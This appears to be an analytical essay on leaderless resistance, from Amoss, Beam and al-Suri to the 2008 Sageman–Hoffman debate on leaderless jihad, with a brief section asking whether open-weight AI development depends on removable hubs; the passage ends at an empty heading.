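# Leaderless resistance, the leaderless jihad debate, and whether open AI development has leaders to remove

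## What it means for a movement to have no leader

Leaderless resistance is a strategy in which individuals and small cells act for a shared cause with no command link to a leadership or to each other. White supremacists, anti-abortion militants, radical environmentalists and animal rights activists have all used it, and analysts have argued since the early 2000s over whether jihadist terrorism works the same way. The strategy is a response to the common counter-terrorism practice of finding a militant group's leaders and arresting or killing them. Even when a movement has no leadership, an opponent may still have quite a lot to remove, because leaders do more than give orders.

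### Hierarchies, cell systems and leaderless resistance

Most militant organizations are command hierarchies, in which orders pass down through the ranks and reports pass back up. *Leaderless resistance today* (Garfinkel, 2003) likens them to companies, with a leader, an inner circle, managers for tasks such as fundraising, and operatives at the bottom. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, who fought for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka, had six formal divisions and an estimated budget of more than $100 million a year. Al-Qaeda, the jihadist organization behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, was much smaller but still had military, political, legal and finance committees. The drawback of a hierarchy is that a well-placed informer or prisoner knows enough to give away a large part of the organization.

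A clandestine cell system keeps the hierarchy but hides most of it from the members. Instructions still come from above, but each cell consists of a few people who know little about anyone outside it, so a single defector can do only limited harm. The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, moved towards this form as the British security forces became more effective. Its smallest cells had two to five members and a fair amount of autonomy, and its leaders saw themselves as guiding the organization and building consensus. A command structure still connected cells whose members had never heard of each other. British officers could work out that structure but not what went on inside the cells.

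Leaderless resistance has neither a leader nor a headquarters. Louis Beam, the white supremacist whose 1983 essay popularized the idea, contrasted his "phantom cells", which report to nobody, with communist cells, which report to a central command. Garfinkel applies the term only to groups that use cells and lack "bidirectional vertical command links", through which superiors send orders down and subordinates send reports up. Many writers use it for any secret organization with cells, or for hub-and-spoke networks, but Garfinkel calls this incorrect. The Provisional IRA, for example, doesn't qualify because its cells, though hard to see into, answered to people who could give them orders.

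The important word in the test is "bidirectional". Suppose an author publishes a tract that names an enemy and recommends certain kinds of target, and strangers act on it. The author has influenced the attackers but never hears from them. The author does not know who they are, cannot call them off, and learns about the attack from the news. Garfinkel accepts that such an author could be a movement's de facto leader, and thinks Beam probably wanted that position. The movement still counts as leaderless. Its cells learn from one another mainly through news coverage. Sympathizers copy the attacks that attract attention and forget the ones that fail.

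A movement that calls itself leaderless may still have leaders. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a campaign against a British animal-testing company, presented itself as a popular movement without official members, and its American branch denied knowing who was breaking the law on its behalf. Garfinkel was unconvinced, because somebody controlled the websites and somebody sent supporters the times and places of protests. The Earth Liberation Front came much closer to being leaderless. Anonymous environmentalists used the name to claim acts of arson and sabotage, none of which needed more than one or two people, and Garfinkel found no sign of internal communication.

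### What a leader supplies

Garfinkel's test is about command, but a person who commands no one can still matter a great deal to a movement. Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership (and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting)*, asks what a terrorist leader does that no one else could do as well, and identifies two functions, inspiration and operational direction. Operational direction covers decisions about strategy and targets, as well as recruitment, finance, logistics and training. It is clearer to divide it into orders and resources, because people can receive money or training without taking orders, and can take orders without receiving money. A leader may therefore supply three things: orders, resources and inspiration.

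Without inspiration, a movement would have few volunteers. Freeman describes this as a collective action problem. If the struggle succeeds, everyone on the militants' side benefits, but those who take part risk prison and death. A sympathizer who considered only their own interests would stay at home and let others fight. A charismatic leader can overcome this problem, and so can an ideology that explains what is wrong, who is to blame and what people may rightly do about it.

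Removing a leader does not necessarily remove everything the leader provided. Inspiration is the easiest to preserve. Freeman uses the sociologist Max Weber's term "routinized" to describe how texts, videos, myths and ceremonies come to carry a leader's message without the leader. Osama bin Laden's writings and recordings had this effect, and people who had never met a member of al-Qaeda acted on its behalf. Orders are harder to preserve, but an organization can stop depending on one person for them. It can divide authority, as the Lebanese movement Hezbollah has done among its Secretary General, its council and its specialized divisions, or it can leave decisions to the lowest level.

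Freeman therefore expects removing a leader to do the most damage when the leader supplies both inspiration and direction, as is typical of young, cult-like groups, and the least when the group no longer depends on the leader for either. The theory has three case studies behind it, from Algeria, Peru and Japan, so it is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a forecast. It may also overstate how long inspiration lasts once it is stored in writing, since a text can survive its author and still lose its readers. Garfinkel argues that a leaderless cause needs a constant supply of new attacks to keep its adherents interested.

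### Directed, remotely guided and inspired plots

Terrorist plots can also be classified by whether the attackers received orders, resources or inspiration from an organization. In a directed plot, the organization's leaders order or control the attack, and they usually provide money or training too. The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the standard example. In an inspired plot, the attackers share an organization's cause but receive no direction from it and find their own resources.

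The remotely guided plot falls between the two: a member of an organization coaches the local perpetrators online without ever meeting them. In *Assessing the Islamic State's Commitment to Attacking the West*, Hegghammer and Nesser (2015) proposed a new typology of links between organizations and attackers. They were apparently the first to treat such plots as a distinct type, according to the security news outlet HSToday, and they called it "remote communication with directives". The Islamic State used this method most. It grew out of the insurgency in Iraq after 2003, declared a caliphate in Iraq and Syria in 2014 and lost its last territory there in 2019.

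Munir Abdulkader, from Ohio, wanted to travel to Syria. In the spring of 2015 Junaid Hussain, a British member of the Islamic State living there, persuaded him over the internet to attack at home instead, and suggested whom to attack. Abdulkader later pleaded guilty. *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017), which draws on court filings and interviews, found that online coaches like Hussain more often encouraged people, put them in touch with others and offered suggestions than controlled them this closely. An FBI official described the pattern as a "hybrid between directed and enabled", in which the coach motivates someone, lists some possible targets and leaves the rest to them. Small sums of money occasionally changed hands, and one American received $700.

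A remotely guided plot always includes some orders or advice, seldom includes resources, and may be hard to tell from an inspired one. Investigators in France at first attributed at least two plots to lone attackers, and only later linked them to Rachid Kassim, an Islamic State member. Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and take an inspired plot for a guided one. Krause (2025), in *The Islamic State's Khorasan Province*, traced seven plots in Europe between 2020 and 2024 to the group's Afghan branch, which mostly contacted sympathizers already living in Europe and guided them through messaging apps. Krause counted a plot only if there was plausible evidence of a connection, such as encrypted messages. This excluded the 2024 plot against a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna, which early reports linked to the branch but prosecutors struggled to connect to it.

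A lone attacker is not necessarily leaderless. Neumann (2026) reports in *The New Grey Zone* that lone actors have carried out most terrorist attacks in Europe since the late 2010s, and Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) attributes most attacks and plots in the European Union to lone actors or small, self-initiated cells. But Neumann adds that jihadist and right-wing movements have celebrated lone attackers in their propaganda and even offered online mentors. The number of attackers at the scene therefore does not show whether a mentor was involved.

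### Decapitation and hubs

Decapitation is the removal of a group's leaders or coordinators, by arrest, killing or legal action, to weaken the group. *Leadership Decapitation*, Jordan's study of terrorist groups from 1970 to 2016, counts only arrest and killing. States use decapitation because they believe a group will collapse, or at least become less dangerous, without the people who run it. It also reassures a frightened public that the government is acting, satisfies a wish for justice, and, when carried out with drones, requires far fewer troops than an invasion.

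When a movement has no leaders to remove, an opponent can look for a hub, which is a person, organization or service that many others in the network depend on. A hub need not command anyone. The Earth Liberation Front's press office said it only received anonymous messages from the arsonists and passed them to the media. If that is true, it gave no orders. It still brought the attacks far more publicity than they would otherwise have had.

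Garfinkel cites the researcher Malcolm Sparrow, who argued that the most valuable targets in a network are both central and difficult to replace. A propaganda website may be central, but it is easy to replace because cheap hosting is available worldwide and search engines will soon lead readers to the new address. A skilled organizer or a rich donor may be harder to replace.

### Al-Qaeda

Much of the argument about leaderless terrorism concerns al-Qaeda, which formed on 11 August 1988, according to the research project Mapping Militants. Its operatives bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, killing 224 people. On 11 September 2001 nineteen of them hijacked four airliners in the United States and killed nearly 3,000. The United States attacked Afghanistan within weeks, and al-Qaeda's leaders fled to Pakistan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *al-Qaeda (a.k.a.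 al-Qaida, al-Qa'ida)*. This senior leadership, based after 2001 mainly in the Afghan-Pakistani border region, is called al-Qaeda Central to distinguish it from the organization's affiliates and admirers. The loss of Afghanistan damaged the leaders' links with their militants and encouraged what the Jewish Virtual Library calls "franchising", in which more localized groups organized their own attacks. By 2008 two prominent terrorism scholars, Marc Sageman and Bruce Hoffman, were openly disputing whether the leadership still directed the threat to the West. Bin Laden led al-Qaeda until American forces killed him in 2011, and his successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, died in 2022. According to ODNI's *Al-Qa'ida* (2026), a profile from the US intelligence community, affiliates in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia now plan and carry out most of the network's operations. The Norwegian Intelligence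 Service's *The terrorist threat to Europe* assesses that the most powerful affiliates are in Africa. It is less clear who leads the whole network. The senior figure Sayf al-Adl lives in Iran, and the UN Monitoring Team's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) notes "lingering questions" about his de facto leadership.

### Open-weight AI models

The open development of artificial intelligence (AI) has nothing to do with violence, but it also involves many people working without a common command. Training an AI model sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Some open-weight models are base models, which a developer has trained from scratch at high cost. Others are derivatives, which people make by adapting, compressing or repackaging a base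 model, often without any contact with its developer. Nobody gives these people orders, and once they have a copy of the weights, the original developer cannot take it back. In that respect they resemble Beam's cells. But every derivative begins with a base model, and somebody has to pay for the computers that train one. The question is whether open AI development is leaderless in the sense that would frustrate an opponent, or whether it depends on a few hubs that a government could remove and nobody could easily replace.

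## The case for fighting without leaders

Leaderless resistance began as advice to American intelligence officers on how to help Eastern Europeans resist communist rule. Thirty years later an American white supremacist turned the idea against the American government, and in 2004 a Syrian jihadist published a very similar theory. All three theorists had seen governments destroy secret organizations and decided that organization was itself the weakness. They disagreed about what would do an organization's work in its absence, and most objections to the doctrine concern how that work would get done.

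### Ulius Amoss and the Polish underground

Ulius Louis Amoss (1895–1961) served in the Second World War with the Office of Strategic Services, the American intelligence agency, where his responsibilities included sabotage and guerrilla warfare. After leaving the armed forces in 1946, he founded a private intelligence service, the International Services of Information Foundation, and edited its newsletter, *INFORM*. The guide to the University of Oregon Libraries' *Ulius L. Amoss papers* credits him with coining the phrase "leaderless resistance". It also records that he gave speeches and, for a time, sold the hair product Grecian Formula 16 to keep the foundation going. Mareš (2020), in *Leaderless Resistance*, calls the foundation a CIA front, but its trouble finding money is a reason to doubt this, since the CIA would presumably have funded it better.

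According to Mareš, who worked from an archive copy of Amoss's essay, Amoss issued it to the American intelligence community in 1953, and *INFORM* reprinted it for the public on 17 April 1962. Beam (1992), in *Leaderless Resistance*, says that Amoss first wrote about the idea on that later date, but Amoss had died on 9 November 1961. Beam evidently mistook the date of the reprint for the date of the essay. He also described Amoss's theories as a defence against a communist takeover of the United States, when the essay was mainly about Poland.

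The fate of Freedom and Independence, a Polish underground organization known as WiN, alarmed Amoss. He believed that the Polish secret police had identified its leader and forced him to work for them. According to Mareš, police agents had actually taken over the leadership and used the organization to deceive the CIA from 1948 to 1952, and hundreds of anti-communist activists were lost as a result. In another case, communist agents inside exile organizations told Warsaw about parachutists the Americans had trained in West Germany, and the Polish authorities arrested the parachutists.

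Amoss concluded that Western agencies should keep exile politicians out of secret work and give it to small groups isolated from one another. The agencies should treat an organization as lost if the enemy had exposed any part of it. He also thought that the large underground movement, with cells everywhere and couriers running between them, was obsolete. He wanted to replace it with a spontaneous popular movement, which Western agencies would encourage by spreading ideas.

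Amoss's example was the armies of the Soviet satellite states. If war broke out, the West would want their soldiers to change sides. An underground organization could not arrange this, and the soldiers would not obey its orders anyway. But they might change sides on their own if enough of them already wanted to. Amoss wrote that for this "we do not need 'leaders'; we need leading ideas".

Amoss expected the leaderless movement's ideas to eventually produce leaders, who would work with Western intelligence. If the police caught some of them, the movement would produce others. The resisters would also have Western governments as powerful allies throughout. Those governments could plan a war or negotiate a peace, so the resisters did not need to be able to do either.

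### Louis Beam's case against organizations

Louis Beam, a Vietnam veteran and Ku Klux Klan leader, published his version of the essay in a Klan newsletter in 1983. Five years later a jury acquitted him of sedition, according to *Louis Beam*, a profile by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights group. He then started a magazine called *The Seditionist*, where he printed a revised version in 1992 that became better known than the first. Beam acknowledged his debt to Amoss, but wrote that Amoss "feared the Communists", whereas Beam "fears the federal government".

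Beam argued that hierarchies, which he called pyramids, were "easy prey" for a government with the resources and the desire to penetrate them. An infiltrator can destroy everything below his own level and often people above it, and electronic surveillance can reveal the chain of command. Beam admired the communists' alternative, a cell system, but thought it was out of reach because it needs central direction, funding from the top and outside support, and his movement had none of them. He concluded that the movement would have to use cells without a centre, so that a government facing a thousand of them would find no single opening through which to destroy much of the movement.

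Beam's argument depends on cells being able to cooperate without communicating. He wrote that people in a movement "have the same general outlook" and "generally react to given situations in similar ways". Because they can also follow events through newspapers, leaflets and computers, he argued, they will recognize the right moment for themselves or take their cue from whoever acts first, without orders.

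Beam offered one piece of historical evidence, the committees of correspondence that opposed British rule before the American Revolution. He said they used remarkably similar tactics without central direction. It is a poor example because, by his own account, the committees passed information to one another and from colony to colony, so they were in regular contact. The Americans also went on to win independence with a congress, an army and a commander-in-chief.

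But Beam had good reason to distrust organizations. *No Longer Alone* (Kaplan, 2022) describes an American radical right so full of informers that distrust turned into despair. Kaplan owns a photograph of three Klansmen proudly displaying a banner stolen from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish organization that monitors extremists. One of the three was reporting to the FBI and another to the ADL.

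Still, Robert Mathews led the Order, the group that most alarmed the government in those years. It formed a few months after Beam's first essay and carried out a series of armoured car robberies and murders. Kaplan writes that it showed the authorities how much violence small and isolated racist groups could commit "with the right leadership".

Beam kept Amoss's leading ideas but had no foreign sponsor. Mareš points out that the white supremacist movement's own strategists had to take the role Amoss had given to American intelligence. They could supply propaganda but had no government behind them to plan a campaign or negotiate its end.

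### Joseph Tommasi's rival claim

The ADL's *Louis Beam* treats Beam as the first important proponent of leaderless resistance. Kaplan's earlier article *Leaderless Resistance* (1997) traces the method further back, to the National Socialist Liberation Front, a neo-Nazi group that emerged in the early 1970s under Joseph Tommasi. An online biography, *Joseph Tommasi*, dates the group to 1969, when it was a youth wing of the American Nazi Party. William Pierce, who supported Tommasi and may have launched the group, later wrote a novel that helped popularize leaderless resistance.

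Tommasi argued that most Americans would never support a revolution, so the committed few should take up arms by themselves without waiting for a majority. Amoss, by contrast, had assumed that most people in Eastern Europe were already on his side and needed only encouragement.

Both accounts of the origin can be true. Tommasi's followers tried something like leaderless resistance first, and Beam, who named only Amoss as his source, later defined it fully. Two of the Front's leaders, David Rust and Karl Hand, acted on Tommasi's advice and received long prison sentences. James Mason stayed out of prison and wrote about them in the group's journal. According to Kaplan, Mason was still influential among American neo-Nazi terrorists about half a century later.

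### Abu Musab al-Suri's "system, not organization"

Abu Musab al-Suri is the nom de guerre of Mustafa Setmariam Nasar, a Syrian jihadist who taught in Afghanistan in the late 1990s. He wrote his main work, *The Global Islamic Resistance Call*, in safe houses after the fall of the Taliban, and a clandestine press published it in December 2004. These details come from the London Review of Books' *Architect of Global Jihad*, a review of the Norwegian scholar Brynjar Lia's biography of him. The *Call* is about 1,600 pages long. By 2007 al-Suri was in American custody.

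Al-Suri was responding to several defeats. He had studied the Islamist revolt that the Syrian government crushed in the early 1980s (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Do al Qaeda Affiliates Actually Have a Plan?*, 2013). He had also seen counter-terrorist agencies become good at breaking up secret organizations, and Lia presents al-Suri's preference for decentralization as a response to their success. The American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 then deprived the jihadists of their bases there, but Cruickshank and Hage Ali (2007), in *Abu Musab Al Suri*, found that he was already hoping before the 11 September attacks to turn al-Qaeda from a vulnerable hierarchy into a decentralized movement.

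Al-Suri's slogan was *nizam, la tanzim*, "system, not organization". In the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Suri's Doctrines for Decentralized Jihadi Training*, Lia explains that the system was to be a kind of template, available anywhere to anyone who wished to take part. People would follow it without joining anything. Al-Suri did not want all jihadists to fight this way. He also wrote of "open fronts", where militants could hold permanent bases and fight openly. But such fronts were hard to establish, and he concluded that for most jihadists "individual terrorism" was the only realistic choice. Beam, too, had turned to acting alone because better options were gone.

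Al-Suri removed the organization but kept the guidance. Black's *Al-Suri's Adaptation of Fourth Generation Warfare Doctrine*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, compares this guidance to "commander's intent", the military practice of telling subordinates what an operation is meant to achieve and letting them choose how. Unlike the author of a template, though, an ordinary commander can hear how the operation is going and change the plan.

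It is uncertain how much al-Suri influenced al-Qaeda. Cruickshank and Hage Ali call him the principal architect of its structure after 2001 and argue that it largely adopted his formula once the Taliban had collapsed. But an organization that has just lost its bases will scatter whether or not anyone has recommended it, so the resemblance between al-Qaeda's structure and his formula is weak evidence of influence. Etches (2019), in *A Man, A Plan, So What?*, notes that the literature emphasizes al-Suri's "presumed impact" and questions how great it was. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's article suggests that he gets this attention because he resembles the terrorism analysts who study him, and they like him for it. The article also describes his strategy as flawed and likely to defeat itself.

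Beam may not have influenced al-Suri directly either. Marc Sageman, whose 2008 book popularized the term "leaderless jihad", saw clear similarities between the two, but Mareš thinks it would be difficult to prove that Islamists had read Beam. The two men may have developed similar ideas because they faced the same problem.

### Whether a shared outlook can replace orders

The premise that people who think alike will act alike is most plausible in Amoss's example. A soldier in a satellite army had only to change sides, and the outbreak of war would have been the signal to do it. Beam's cells had no such signal. They were to act when they felt "the time is ripe", and people who hate the same enemy can disagree about that for years. They can also disagree about whom to attack and which acts would disgrace the cause. In an ordinary organization someone settles these questions, even if they settle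 them badly.

The collective action problem that Freeman describes is also worse for a cell that cannot communicate. Beam's advice to take a cue from those who act first helps everyone else, but not whoever has to move first. That person faces prison or death without knowing whether anyone will follow, and achieves very little if nobody does.

Secrecy can also defeat the purpose of an attack. Joseph Paul Franklin, whom the American Nazi Party had expelled, shot people across the United States. He acted alone, which in one respect made him an ideal leaderless fighter, since no accomplice could betray him. But he did not claim his crimes for the cause, so police and the public took them for local criminal violence. This helped him stay free longer, but it also kept the shootings from having any political effect. Kaplan considers Franklin's influence on the movement posthumous at best, and attributes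 it to a novel that Pierce based on his career.

The attack most often cited as leaderless resistance is the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols killed 168 people. In a 1997 article, Kaplan asks whether the bombing was leaderless resistance or a call for mass mobilization. If it was a call, no mass mobilization followed. PONARS Eurasia's *The Boston Bombings* concludes that the leaderless movement the far right hoped for never materialized, though radical environmentalists had more success with the idea.

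Beam's premise looks stronger after the far-right attacks of the late 2010s. Several attackers streamed their violence or published manifestos, and later attackers quoted the earlier ones, much as Beam had expected people to follow those who went before them. Mareš cautions that it is unclear whether all the attackers saw themselves as part of a resistance movement, and he does not think that admiring an earlier killer makes an attack leaderless resistance. Amoss and Beam had both hoped for much more than a series of crimes that imitate each other. They wanted a broad movement that could grow into an effective fighting force, but Mareš finds that only lone attackers and small cells have appeared.

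### Survival and its price

Garfinkel regards a movement's adoption of leaderless resistance as "an admission of failure". The strategy provides no way to plan a campaign, build broad political support or end the violence once the movement has achieved its aims. It may produce a long series of attacks, but Garfinkel thinks its lack of structure prevents it from achieving political change, which requires people to organize and make decisions.

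Bargaining is also impossible, because a government has nobody to offer concessions to and nobody in the movement can promise a ceasefire in return. Garfinkel contrasts this with groups such as the Provisional IRA, which worked so hard on their organizations that they largely evolved beyond terrorism. An organization has assets and relationships to protect, and violence puts them at risk. In a leaderless movement, people who become more moderate leave, but their earlier writings and actions continue to attract recruits. Garfinkel says there is no "off" switch, which is bad for both the movement and everyone it threatens.

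Beam conceded some of this in advance. He admitted that "much could be said against this type of structure", but called leaderless resistance "a child of necessity" because the alternatives had failed. An organization that the police have thoroughly infiltrated cannot plan, bargain or build support either, and a movement must survive before it can do anything else. This argument has some force. Gruen (2010), in *Leadership vs. Leaderless Resistance*, found that the leaders of the prominent white separatist groups had by then died or gone to prison, and that their organizations had fractured. Militants in that position did not have the option of a strong hierarchy. The political scientist Leonard Weinberg argued in 2019 that the FBI's evident inability to identify lone attackers in advance supported Beam's case.

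Garfinkel agrees that leaderless movements are remarkably resilient to informers, and describes the strategy as a last-ditch effort to keep a struggle alive. But the people who fight for such a movement fare much worse than the movement itself. Kaplan judges that lone attacks in the twentieth century were largely ineffectual and mainly put the attackers in prison.

Beam also claimed that nothing suits a government better than an enemy united under one command. But Mareš suggests that if scattered resisters seem about to form a well-organized movement, the authorities may have reason to keep them scattered for a while. A weak government might give way under many uncoordinated attacks, but one that can withstand them can eliminate its opponents step by step, because they cannot form an army.

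Amoss would have answered that the leaderless stage is temporary and that leaders will emerge. But Mareš cites the political scientists Richard Matthew and George Shambaugh, who argued that a terrorist network becomes easier to target as it becomes more hierarchical. Garfinkel expects any successful leaderless movement to become easier to target too, because success attracts fan clubs and support groups, which form a network that investigators can map. It is difficult to see how a movement could stay scattered enough to be hard to destroy and also organize itself well enough to win. Amoss could hope to avoid this choice because Western armies might do the winning, but Beam had no such ally.

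### The theorist as leader

The men who recommended leaderlessness were prominent in their movements. Beam had been a senior official of both the Klan and the Aryan Nations, and the Southern Poverty Law Center calls him a mentor to terrorists who went on to murder, rob and counterfeit. His first essay on the dangers of hierarchy appeared in the newsletter of a strongly hierarchical organization. He also announced a computer network for the movement, the Aryan Liberty Net. Cells that never meet need to hear the same news and read the same arguments if they are to react alike, and whoever supplies these has considerable influence over what the cells do.

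Most accounts explain leaderless resistance as protection against infiltration, but Joosse (2014), in *Leaderless Resistance, Radical Environmentalism, and Asymmetrical Warfare*, disputes that this is its main function. In later work Joosse describes it as a rhetorical construct that "lifts the spirits" of those who preach it and of the lone attackers who might respond. It can make a man planning violence alone feel that he belongs to an army, and a writer with few followers feel that he leads it.

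Such a writer may be easier to find than his readers, because he has to publish. In the United States he can claim that the First Amendment protects his writing. Garfinkel thought this protection might have limits, and pointed to a federal appeals court ruling about an anti-abortion website. If a writer's statements amount to a "true threat", victims may be able to sue him, and prosecutors might charge him with conspiracy.

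## The 2008 dispute between Marc Sageman and Bruce Hoffman

The dispute between Marc Sageman and Bruce Hoffman began with Sageman's book *Leaderless Jihad* (2008). Sageman, a psychiatrist and sociologist, argued that most of the jihadist threat to the West now came from small groups of friends who had no contact with al-Qaeda. He claimed that the leaderless jihad al-Suri had recommended as a strategy had already come about, largely without anyone planning it. Hoffman, a historian at Georgetown University, answered in *Foreign Affairs* that al-Qaeda had rebuilt itself in Pakistan and was directing attacks again.

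Both men had long experience of the subject. Sageman joined the CIA in 1984, worked with the Afghan fighters opposing the Soviet Union, and later became scholar-in-residence at the New York Police Department. Hoffman had been a senior executive at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and had written *Inside Terrorism*, one of the most cited books in the field. Sciolino and Schmitt (2008) reported in the New York Times article *A Not Very Private Feud Over Terrorism* that officials from the White House to the CIA acknowledged the debate mattered to the government's assessment of the threat.

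### The "bunch of guys"

Sageman's first book, *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004), drew on the biographies of 172 jihadists. For *Leaderless Jihad* he expanded the collection to more than 500. According to a summary of the book from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, he started with the nineteen hijackers of 11 September 2001 and added others who threatened the West for the same cause. He took his information from captured documents, court records, journalism and academic publications. He left out groups such as Hamas, which fought enemies closer to home.

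Sageman thought the usual ways of explaining terrorism were unscientific. A biographer can always find something in a terrorist's past that seems to account for the violence, but many people with similar pasts never hurt anyone. Social conditions such as poverty are no better an explanation, because they change slowly, while campaigns of terrorism can spread and collapse within a few years. Sageman proposed a "middle-range analysis" of terrorists' relationships with one another and with the people and ideas around them.

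His figures contradicted several popular beliefs. Most of the terrorists were middle class and had attended university, only 13% had been to a religious school, and very few had a mental disorder. About two thirds had friends already involved in terrorism, and about another fifth had close relatives who were. About 84% were living outside their family's country of origin, as expatriates or as descendants of Muslim immigrants to the West.

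Sageman and his colleagues called the resulting theory the "bunch of guys". Young men far from home make friends, become angry about the same things and decide together to fight. The friendship usually comes before the ideology. Sageman was surprised to find that al-Qaeda had no recruitment drive, committee or budget. The Hamburg students who took part in the 11 September attacks had gone looking for al-Qaeda, as had the men who bombed London's transport system on 7 July 2005.

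The theory offers an answer to the collective action problem that Freeman describes. Someone who would not risk prison or death for a distant cause might do so for close friends who expect it. Beam's isolated fighter has no such friends, which may be one reason so few people acted on Beam's advice.

In *Leaderless Jihad*, a review in The New Republic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein supports part of this account with evidence from outside terrorism. He and two colleagues had asked about 3,000 people, in 500 mock juries of six, to set damages in a personal injury case. When jurors began very outraged, discussion made them angrier, and a jury's award was often at least as high as the highest any member had favoured beforehand. Psychologists call this group polarization, and they have found it in more than a dozen countries.

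Sunstein objected that the database contained only terrorists. Even if Sageman could show that a hundred groups of friends had become more extreme and turned to terrorism, friendship would explain nothing if another 800 groups had not changed and 100 had become more moderate. Sageman had no comparison group to rule this out, and he offered no statistical analysis of how his 500 subjects had reached their decisions.

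This is a serious problem for Sageman's theory of why people become terrorists. It matters less to his dispute with Hoffman, which was about whether the terrorists took direction from al-Qaeda. Scholars could answer that question with a database containing only terrorists, if it recorded their contacts with the group and other scholars could check it.

### How radicalization works

Sageman described radicalization in four parts. He presented them to a Senate committee in June 2007, shortly before the book appeared. *Radicalization of Global Islamist Terrorists* (Sageman, 2007) is the written version.

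The process involves moral outrage at an event such as a massacre, a rape or a police raid. Before 2003 the outrage was mainly about the killing of Muslims in places such as Bosnia, Chechnya and Kashmir. Afterwards it was mainly about the war in Iraq, although Sageman pointed out that the war could not have created the movement, which had already carried out the 11 September attacks.

Outrage leads to terrorism only when people see all these wrongs as part of a single Western "war against Islam". Sageman thought that other analysts had paid far too much attention to ideology. After following several terrorism trials, he concluded that the defendants were not religious scholars or intellectuals, that they wanted to be heroes, and that their feelings explained more than their ideas did.

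The interpretation also has to fit a person's own experience. A young man who believes that employers reject him because he is Muslim will more easily believe that the West is hostile to Muslims everywhere.

Even then, most angry people do no more than complain. Sageman argues that a few become terrorists because a network mobilizes them, whether it is a neighbourhood gang, a student society or a study group at a radical mosque. The members confirm each other's grievances and withdraw from everyone else. Those who think the group has gone too far leave, and the people who remain are more extreme and more devoted to each other. About half of the networks in Sageman's sample came from just twelve Islamic institutions around the world.

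Sageman insisted that these could occur in any order. This makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any jihadist's life will contain some outrage, some grievance and some like-minded friends. But it shows how terrorism could arise without al-Qaeda's leaders. Their propaganda might help spread the idea of a war against Islam, but they would not need to give an order or even know that the group of friends existed.

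### Europe and the United States

Sageman used the same four parts to explain why Europe had suffered several jihadist attacks since 2001 and the United States had not. European police had made more than 2,300 arrests related to Islamist terrorism, compared with about 60 in the United States. Relative to the Muslim population, the European arrest rate was about six times as high. He argued that more aggressive policing in Europe did not explain the difference, because American authorities tended to arrest suspects earlier in their plots.

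People in the United States and Europe saw the same pictures from Iraq, so Sageman looked for the difference in how they interpreted them. He thought the American idea of a melting pot left room for newcomers, while European national identities tended to exclude them. In one poll, 71% of Muslim Americans said they believed in the American Dream, a higher proportion than among Americans in general. When Sageman asked Muslims why they had failed at something, those in Europe tended to answer "I'm Muslim," while those in the United States usually said they had not tried hard enough.

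The United States had admitted many Muslim engineers, doctors and professors, while Europe had brought in unskilled labourers to rebuild after the Second World War. Young Muslim men in Europe were two to three times as likely to be unemployed as other young men. Sageman also blamed European welfare payments, which he said let a few of them spend all day talking about jihad.

Sunstein doubted that openness explained so much. Britain had worked hard to be multicultural but had still produced a great deal of terrorism, and the United States had produced terrorists too, such as the Lackawanna Six. Britain was also where al-Qaeda's connections were strongest, which later became one of Hoffman's main points.

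### The internet and David Tucker's objection

Before the internet, a group of friends who wanted to join al-Qaeda had to find it in person. Sageman believed that from about 2004 much of radicalization had moved to online discussion, partly because the police had begun to watch radical mosques. He thought that conversation in forums and chat rooms changed people, while propaganda websites merely confirmed what their visitors already believed. Anyone who disagreed could leave for another forum, so the people who stayed came to think that everybody shared their opinions.

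Sageman described the case of Younis Tsouli, who had no record of fighting. In early 2004 Tsouli received invitations to two password-protected jihadist forums, where other members soon deferred to him because he was good with computers. The leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq eventually praised him. Sageman thought this showed that power had moved from the old leaders to previously unknown sympathizers. The movement's members were also getting younger, from an average age of 26 in his 2004 sample to 20 among people arrested since 2006.

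In his Senate testimony, Sageman called the discussion on "half a dozen influential forums" the movement's true leader. The movement would still be leaderless by Garfinkel's test, because a discussion cannot issue orders or receive reports. But the forums are hubs, because a worldwide movement depends on just half a dozen of them. Sageman suggested encouraging young Muslims who rejected violence to join the forums and argue with the others.

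David Tucker of the Naval Postgraduate School challenged this part of the book two years later in *Jihad Dramatically Transformed* (2010). He pointed out that governments should shift resources towards countering online recruitment if Sageman was right, but would waste those resources if he was wrong.

Tucker reviewed the six cases Sageman had relied on. In two of them, bombings in Madrid and Cairo, Sageman mentioned only that the attackers had used material from the internet, as the 11 September hijackers had done earlier. In the other four, the plotters had talked to each other both online and in person, and they had first met online in only one, a German case. In three of the six, the plotters had first met at a mosque or in a religious group, although Sageman had argued that such places lost their importance after 2004.

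Sageman had also written that feelings formed online were stronger "in almost every measurement" than those formed offline, citing a single review of psychological research. Tucker looked up the review and found that it described two experiments in which people who first met online liked each other more than people who first met in person. It also reported that bankers and students found offline communication better for forming close relationships.

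Tucker also used records that American forces had captured in Iraq. Of 177 foreign fighters, 97% had met their recruiter through friends, family or religion, and only 3.4% mentioned the internet. These men came from the Middle East and North Africa, where fewer people were online, so they are a poor guide to radicalization in London or Toronto. But Tucker found a similar pattern in recent American cases. Bryant Neal Vinas, for example, reportedly converted to Islam because of al-Qaeda videos, but then attended a mosque that extremists frequented and reached al-Qaeda in Pakistan with a friend's help.

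Tucker showed that Sageman had not proved his claim, though he did not quite show it was false, because friends who meet at a mosque may still do most of their radicalizing online. In the following decade, Islamic State members guided plots remotely, which showed that a stranger could win someone's trust over the internet. But those strangers belonged to an organization. The internet had made it easier for leaders to reach distant sympathizers as well as for sympathizers to do without leaders.

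### "Not dead" but "contained operationally"

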